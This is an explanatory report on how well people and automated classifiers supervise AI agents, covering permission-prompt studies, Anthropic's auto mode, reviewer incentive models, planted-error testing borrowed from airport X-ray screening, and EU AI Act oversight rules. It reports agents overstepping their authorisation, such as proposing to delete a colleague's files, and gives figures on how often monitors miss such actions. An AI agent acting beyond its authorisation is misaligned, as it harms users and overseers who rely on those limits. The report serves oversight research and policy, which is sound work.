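To measure detection, researchers have to know where the errors are. Anthropic hired an outside firm to run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. At that rate, a reviewer would catch nine or ten of the 70 harmful requests in the example above, much closer to the random reviewer's result than to the perfect reviewer's.

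Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Developers call this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents in this way wears down the abilities it depends on. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

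The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a dangerous command put nothing of their own at risk. Developers would probably take more care with their own files, so the study may understate how many dangerous commands developers catch. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative that it compared with the testers. It did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

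People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action caught about 60 per cent of these overreaches. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions were overreaches, which regularly reminded participants to pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to the conditions that produce automation complacency.

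Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They still let through about 60 per cent of the overreaches. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them at the time.

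Errors in finished code can be harder to spot than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks participants could run, and the instructions stated that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

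Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though there were only seven and six people in these groups. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that Claude Code's experienced users have learned where to look, although the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

The study also tested several supervision metrics. Gaze, heart rate, breathing and the amount of typing and cursor movement did not reliably distinguish tasks in which participants fixed the defect from those in which they missed it. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code rather than checking it. Participants who fixed the defect also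 spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A deployer that treated keyboard activity as a sign of supervision could therefore penalise careful reviewers.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

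A supervisor can read an agent's whole log and still be wrong about what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps. On a task comparing annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium, ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another attempt, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

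The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. In the third study, a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). Accuracy improved by only 0.18. When participants missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 higher with the new interface. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but a deployer shouldn't treat faster and more confident reviews as proof that the reviews are better.

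### How developers say they supervise

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it had done. An approval log would miss much of this supervision. But the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct, which is how people missed the hidden defects in the Python study. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

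Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. People tend to report more care than they take, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. However, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, which fits Anthropic's account of active monitoring.

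*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, casts more doubt on that account. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with more safeguards. The respondents were not a representative sample, and these are correlations, so some of the developers may have been working where mistakes did little harm. Yet the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action.

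Wu and colleagues also found that, of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Reviewing the finished code therefore gives a company only limited reassurance. A reviewer may find a bug, but won't learn from the code that the agent opened a file of passwords or deleted somebody's data along the way. A log of the agent's actions would show those events, but only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

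### When software approves the actions

Companies have responded to approval fatigue by handing approval to software. Anthropic introduced "auto mode" in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar feature that is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that the feature blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. They give no error rates, and a low blocking rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate from a person.

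According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses a separate model, called a classifier, to decide from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence the decision. It also withholds what the agent has read, which might contain instructions hidden by an attacker. A quick check approves most actions, and a slower one reconsiders the rest. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

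Reported error rates vary widely. The outside tests in the table come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Unauthorised or dangerous actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
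| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

Anthropic's 17 per cent is based on only 52 actions, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Even so, Anthropic's classifier clearly did better than the paid testers on the same commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including all but six of those the testers refused, so having people review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated approval is better than constant prompts but points to the 11 per cent that still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions.

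Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may have flagged sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

Miss rates were much higher in the outside tests mainly because users had left some limits unstated. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not consistently do better.

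This is the best argument for keeping a person involved, because users know whose files they meant. They can apply that knowledge when they read each prompt, or write it down at the start. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the share of unauthorised actions that the checkers approved fell to 8 per cent for Claude Code, 20 per cent for Qwen Code and 20 to 26 per cent for Codex. The checkers also blocked fewer acceptable actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case, because the added limits matched the benchmark's own definition of an unauthorised action. Real users will forget some of the limits that matter.

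### What a company can still claim

Once software approves the actions, a company can't truthfully say that a person approves each one. It might still truthfully say that a person sets the limits, watches the agent and can stop it, or reviews the finished work. Written limits provide good evidence because an inspector can read them and test whether the software enforces them. A record of interruptions shows that somebody was watching at those moments, but an absence of interruptions could mean either that the agent worked well or that the developer wasn't watching. To support a claim of later review, the company would need records of what the reviewer examined and a separate check on actions that leave no trace in the code.

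Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since prompts slow its customers down, but its testers' results support the argument. Each tester responded to a prompt that contained the dangerous command, so the log would show a human decision in all 1,053 cases, even though testers approved the command in 910 of them.

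Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A company that follows this advice will have to show that its reviews are careful.

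## Planted errors in airport screening and AI review

A deployer that wants careful reviews must give its reviewers an incentive to check carefully, and that incentive weakens as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI is rarely wrong, reviewers spend nearly all their effort confirming correct outputs, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by limiting its use of advanced AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

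Airports have long used a different response. They plant fictional weapons in the X-ray images that security staff inspect, and record who spots them.

### The price of attention

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe the problem with a simple model. In each case, the AI gives a wrong output with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of *c(e)*. If the AI has made an error, the reviewer catches it with probability *q(e)*. An error survives only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the final output is correct with probability

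1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*).

In the simplest version, *q(e) = e* and *c(e) = e²/2*. Half effort then catches half the errors and costs the reviewer 0.125 per case, while full effort catches them all and costs 0.5. If the employer pays *R* for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain from a case is

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e²/2*,

which is largest when *e = pR*. To get half effort, the employer must therefore pay *R = 0.5/p*:

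| AI's error rate | Pay per correct output | Expected pay with half effort | Expected pay with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

Half effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by only 0.25, however reliable the AI is. The employer spends the rest on outputs that the AI would have got right anyway.

An employer could avoid this waste by paying a small wage and fining the reviewer 50 for each error that got through. But that is 400 times what half effort on a case costs the reviewer, and few employees would accept such a fine. The model doesn't allow negative pay. The threat of dismissal works a little like a fine, but the reviewer can lose no more than the job is worth to them.

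Yin and colleagues also prove a more general result about rules that base pay only on which final outputs were correct, including bonuses for overall accuracy and random spot checks. Under any such rule, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the expected pay needed must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, though more elaborate rules might slow this growth.

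### Ways around the result

The proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate, and an employer that knows *p* can do much better. Suppose *p* is 1 per cent and the employer pays a bonus of 82 for each batch of 100 cases in which every output is correct. The reviewer's best choice is then half effort, and the expected pay is only about 0.5 per case. But the employer would have to check whether all 100 outputs are correct, which could mean repeating the whole review. The contract would also need changing when the AI improves, because if an upgrade cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the same bonus would produce an effort of only about 0.07.

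The result also assumes that the employer sees only whether the final output is correct. Most review software could also record whether the reviewer changed the AI's answer. Holmström's informativeness principle implies that this record is worth using, because it separates errors the reviewer corrected from cases the AI got right by itself. If the employer pays a bounty *b* for each genuine correction, the reviewer chooses *e = pb*. At an error rate of 1 per cent, half effort again requires a payment of 50, but the employer now makes that payment in only one case in 200. The expected cost is 0.25 per case however small *p* becomes, because the employer pays the bounty less often as it gets larger.

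So incentives need not collapse if employers can observe and reward corrections, but bounties have practical problems. The size of the bounty has to depend on the AI's error rate, which the employer may not know. If the AI errs once in 10,000 cases, the bounty has to be 5,000, and a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a month would earn one about every 20 months. Few people would stay attentive for a reward that distant, and those who dislike risk would want more than 0.25 per case on average. Bounties also give reviewers an interest in the AI making mistakes, and a list of corrections leaves out the errors that everybody missed.

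Employers can also concentrate review effort where the AI is likely to fail. The Wharton summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI errs in 1 per cent of cases, and all its errors fall within an identifiable 5 per cent of cases. Its error rate in that group is 20 per cent, and a payment of 2.5 per correct output is enough for half effort.

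Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a similar idea on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with advice from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results, while the flat bonus led people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy. However, the targeted bonus would not address errors that an AI makes with high confidence.

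Holstein and colleagues also show that people may sensibly defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a right answer earns £1, a wrong one costs £1, and solving a case takes effort worth 20 pence. Someone who would be right 95 per cent of the time does just as well by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, and telling them to try harder doesn't change that.

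### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check less when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each screen 44 applications for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured respondents' maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

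Some recruiters, chosen at random, got recommendations from an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time. Others got one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, a near-perfect one, or none. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was and paid them their hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted. After adjustment for differences between the recruiters, the main results were roughly:

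| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

The difference in time between the two AI groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in correct decisions could be (*p*-value about 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, a borderline statistically significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking a more accurate AI, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse.

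Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so perhaps the weaker AI made people work harder, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters with the better AI were right about 74 per cent of the time, but they could have reached 85 per cent by copying it. An employer that cared only about accuracy would have done best to let that AI decide alone.

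Unlike the recruiters in this experiment, real supervisors may not know how reliable their AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get the best joint performance from a lower-quality AI, because it keeps people alert. But a worse AI also makes more real mistakes. An employer can instead keep the better AI and add planted mistakes.

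### How threat image projection works

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of bags, hardly any of which contain a gun or a bomb. Threat image projection (TIP) shows screeners fictional threats to find. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a planned test for the US Federal Aviation Administration of whether the fictional images were as realistic as real ones. The defence company QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported Britain's regulated TIP scheme for more than 20 years.

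Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the version for cabin baggage works:

1. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. It does this for between 1 and 4 per cent of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional.
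3. If it was, the system records a hit, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.
4. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
5. If the screener lets a fictional item through, the system records a miss.

The airport can therefore calculate what share of planted items each screener detects during ordinary work, which it could not learn from an approval rate. EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take extra training, and many airports also make them pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

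### Whether the scores predict real detection

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images are needed to tell good screeners from bad ones. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is that this share should be at least 80 per cent. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the period. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

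The scores distinguished less well between screeners over time because average detection rose and more screeners scored close to the maximum. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year.

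They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items. Those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. Their larger study considerably strengthens the evidence for a link, although it covers only one airport.

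The scores are more trustworthy as a ranking than as detection rates. Screeners detected planted images more often than real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90 per cent to find 90 per cent of actual threats. The size of the gap also depends on how hard the auditors made the covert tests.

A screener can also get a high score by flagging too many bags, since one who pressed the button for every bag would catch every planted weapon. The data from this airport did not include a usable false-alarm rate. Systems that insert an image of a whole bag can also insert images of harmless bags, which lets them measure false alarms as well as misses.

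### How planting restores the incentive

Yin and colleagues propose much the same method for reviewing AI outputs. The employer deliberately makes the AI give a wrong output in a random share *ρ* of cases, and pays a bonus *b* each time the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer can't tell which cases are planted and has to choose an effort before finding out. The expected gain is

*ρbe* − *e²/2*,

so the best choice is *e = ρb*. With a planting rate of 2 per cent and a bonus of 25, the reviewer chooses half effort, whether the AI errs once in ten cases or once in a million.

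The bonuses cost 0.02 × 0.5 × 25 = 0.25 per case on average, the same as bounties for natural errors. But the employer sets the planting rate and doesn't need to know how often the AI fails. A reviewer with 1,000 cases a month would earn about ten bonuses each month, instead of one every 20 months. The employer also knows which planted errors the reviewer missed, so it can calculate their detection rate.

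The incentive works only if reviewers know the employer is planting errors. Planting them secretly would measure reviewers' attention without giving them a reason to be more attentive. The employer must also pay for making the planted cases and for the time people spend on them.

In experiments with simulated reviewers, Yin and colleagues found that the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by 70 to 80 per cent. The simulated reviewers chose their effort by the model's own formula, so this estimate assumes that people behave as the model predicts, which the experiments did not test.

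### Rare errors and vigilance

Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, which suggests that pay alone may not keep detection high. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies in which making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Filming them improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. A deployer that relies on cameras or a minimum review time could face the same problem.

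Planted targets did help in experiments by Becker and colleagues, who asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 per cent of displays. When they mixed 50 extra displays containing a T in with 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a harder version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent. False alarms hardly changed. Another experiment suggested that planting worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback that came with it.

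Planted errors change the vigilance they are supposed to measure. If an AI errs in 1 per cent of cases and the employer plants errors in another 2 per cent, reviewers see errors about three times as often as they otherwise would. This helps while the planting continues, but the benefit may fade once the planting stops, as it did for insured drivers after monitoring ended.

Planting may do less to preserve reviewers' skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn by dealing with an AI's failures and lose skill when they leave cases to it. To stay equally skilled, they must work on a share of cases equal to

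*γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how quickly people learn from failures and *γ* is how quickly unused skill fades. If *φ* and *γ* are equal, the share is 91 per cent when the AI fails in a tenth of cases and 99 per cent when it fails in a hundredth. Planting errors in another 2 per cent of cases would only reduce the 99 to 97 per cent. The basic model may be too pessimistic, because people can also learn from checking correct outputs. But the required share still rises with reliability unless correct outputs teach as much as failures do.

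### How many planted errors a test needs

A deployer can also use planted errors to test a specific claim, such as that a reviewer catches at least 95 per cent of errors. If the true detection rate is *d*, and the reviewer catches or misses each planted error independently, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *dⁿ*. For a rate of 95 per cent and 59 planted errors, this is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

A reviewer whose true detection rate is below 95 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of catching all 59 planted errors. A perfect score therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the rate is at least 95 per cent. At a planting rate of 2 per cent, it takes about 2,950 cases to include 59 planted errors.

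| Detection rate claimed | Planted errors needed, all caught | Cases at a 2% planting rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 1,450 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 2,950 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 14,950 |

The Cigna doctor who signed about 60,000 denials in a month would have gone through 2,950 cases in about a day. Someone who reviews 20 cases a day would need seven months, by which time the AI may have changed. Planting errors in 10 per cent of cases would shorten the test to 590 cases, but would make errors much more common than in normal work.

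Requiring a perfect score would fail many good reviewers. Someone who truly catches 99 per cent of errors has only a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59. With 93 planted errors, the deployer could allow one miss and support the same claim of 95 per cent, and that reviewer would pass about three times in four.

Exposing bad supervision takes much less work. The first ten planted errors would take about 500 cases to appear, and if a reviewer misses all ten, the deployer can be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is below 26 per cent.

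Pooling results across a team makes the test faster, but the average can hide people who have stopped checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a model that tiny differences in people's ability to verify an AI's work can lead to sharply different behaviour. If ten people share cases equally, and nine catch every error while one catches none, the team's average detection rate is 90 per cent, but a tenth of its cases get no effective review.

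### Planted errors that look planted

A reviewer who can recognise planted errors can catch them without looking for real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 34 per cent either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were far more common when the software added the weapon to loose items in a tray (65 per cent) than to a bag (8 per cent).

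Suppose that, in the model, reviewers instantly recognise 34 per cent of planted errors and correct them without effort. Only about 1.3 per cent of the remaining cases are planted, so reviewers' effort on the remaining cases falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Their test score rises because they now catch 56 per cent of planted errors, but they catch only 33 per cent of the AI's own errors, a third fewer than before.

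Airport screeners probably don't recognise nearly that many at a glance. An image can look odd on careful inspection but go unnoticed in a quick search, and these screeners had an hour of instruction about flaws before they rated anything. Yin and colleagues also note that some incentive remains as long as reviewers can't identify every planted error. Even so, a deployer should periodically ask its reviewers which cases they think are planted, and replace the ones they can identify.

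Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look natural. But an employer can only reuse mistakes that somebody noticed, and these tend to be easier to spot, so the measured detection rate will tend to be too high.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Some real failures will look unlike any of the planted errors, and practice with those errors may not help reviewers find them. Becker and colleagues tested this by asking students to look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students tended to look first at letters that resembled the target the researchers planted more often, which might explain the result.

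The participants were students searching for letters, and professional reviewers may bring broader knowledge. But the result suggests that deployers should say a detection rate applies only to the types of error they planted. A claims reviewer might catch every planted coding mistake, for example, and still miss that the AI had started misreading a new kind of medical report. Deployers can reduce this problem by planting many kinds of error and adding new ones as they discover them, but they can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

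Covert tests help for a similar reason. They let outsiders try methods that the people who built the image library did not think of, and they test the manual bag search as well as the X-ray inspection. Buser and colleagues therefore advise against replacing them with TIP. They also warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no fictional item.

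### When a planted error gets through

A fictional gun that an airport screener misses is harmless because it exists only on the screen, but a planted error in AI review, if missed, could lead to someone being refused treatment or a file being deleted. The deployer therefore needs software that intercepts each planted case after the reviewer decides and before the decision takes effect.

The software that intercepts planted errors can fail too. Suppose a deployer plants errors in 2 per cent of cases, reviewers miss half of them, and the software fails to stop one missed error in 1,000. Then one planted error causes harm in every 100,000 cases. If the AI errs in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers miss half of those errors, 500 natural errors also get through in every 100,000 cases, so the extra one hardly matters. But if the AI errs only once in 100,000 cases, planted errors would do twice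 as much damage as natural ones. The safeguards around planted errors therefore need to be most reliable when the AI is very reliable, which is also when reviewers have the least reason to stay alert.

Some kinds of supervision can't be tested with planted errors. A carmaker can't steer customers towards pedestrians to see whether they react. It could run such tests in a simulator or on a track, as Volvo did, but drivers there know they are in a study.

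### Use in AI review

Data-labelling companies already do something similar, mixing in "gold" items, whose correct answers they know, to screen workers and decide on bonuses. This worked well when people labelled everything themselves, but less well when an AI suggests each label. If the AI is right on 99 per cent of the gold items, a worker who copies every suggestion scores 99 per cent. To test whether the worker is checking, the company has to show wrong suggestions with some gold items.

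Anthropic's study of coding agents used this method, planting one dangerous command in each session. An employer could run a similar test on its own developers, using commands that look dangerous but that the software never executes. The EDPS checklist recommends artificial anomalies, but there doesn't appear to be a published account of an insurer, employer or public agency that routinely plants errors in its reviewers' work and reports how many they catch.

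A deployer that runs such a test on its own reviewers has a reason to plant easy errors. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, keep them secret and report misses and false alarms together. In a process like Cigna's, an auditor could insert claims from fictional patients whose medical files clearly justified payment. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the files would deny nearly all of these claims.

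## The EU AI Act and the evidence deployers must keep

An auditor who wants to plant errors in a company's reviews, or read its logs, needs either the company's consent or a law that requires the company to cooperate. The EU adopted such a law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps decide which workers to dismiss. Cars are mostly exempt from these duties because vehicle-approval law, which RDW applied to Tesla's system, covers them instead.

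The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Four articles matter most for supervision:

| Article | Who must act | What must exist | What must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Automatic recording of events | The logs must help people trace risks and monitor the system |
| 14 | Provider | Means to understand, overrule and stop the system | A person must be able to oversee it effectively |
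| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months | Nothing further |
| 26 | Deployer | Assigned supervisors, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | Supervisors must have competence, training, authority and support |

None of these articles requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the supervisor catches. However, Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An employer could therefore look up how accurate its ranking software is, but would have no figure for how many of the software's errors its recruiters catch.

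### What the provider must build

Article 14 comes closest to a test of performance because it uses the word "effectively", but it governs what the design must allow rather than what supervisors do. Langer and colleagues report Lauber-Rönsberg's observation that the Act specifies little about technical design. The provider chooses the oversight measures and can leave some for the deployer to carry out.

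The measures must also help supervisors remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer sets the workload and decides how to treat employees who overrule the system. They also think automation bias is hard to prove, because the true outcome is often unknown. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias and human-AI interaction.

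The Act requires a specific number of supervisors in only one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that a second person who merely countersigns does not satisfy this rule, so two signatures alone, like those in Uber's procedure, would not be enough.

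### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no staffing level, caseload or review time. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities, and stop using it. That protects the public, but a deployer may avoid looking hard for problems because finding one could force it to stop using the system. The separate duty to monitor the system should counter this, although it sets no minimum amount of checking. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty if they follow the internal-governance rules in financial services law.

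The six-month minimum applies only to logs the deployer controls, and data-protection law can override it. Six months is short for hiring. If an employer rejects someone in January, and the applicant learns in September that the software scored women lower, the employer may already have deleted the log. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so an employer would be wise to keep the logs at least until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed.

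National market surveillance authorities, which enforce these duties, can demand documents from deployers and inspect their premises. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents kept under the Act. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, covers technical documentation, impact assessments and monitoring after sale. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask for technical tests. These tests would examine the software, not the people who review its output.

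### Postponed duties and unfinished guidance

None of the four articles applies yet. They were due to cover recruitment systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives recruitment as an example of an Annex III use, and safety components in medical devices or machinery as examples of Annex I systems. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explains that the duties have barely changed. The Commission justified the delay partly on the grounds that technical standards and guidance needed to be ready.

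The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). They run to 167 pages, Hogan Lovells notes, but only help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines, so they contain no test of whether supervision works. The draft is also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

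Technical standards could matter more, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to Serbia's standards institute, ISS, the standards bodies originally planned a single standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. They have since split it into parts.

CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, groups the events to log by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, detecting substantial modifications and helping the deployer monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, it also covers recording who took part in the review. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted in June that neither this draft nor the related international standard was final.

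The draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out in Germany on 7 August, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. Its contents list shows separate clauses for reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover how quickly a supervisor must react, overload, and cases in which nobody could intervene in time.

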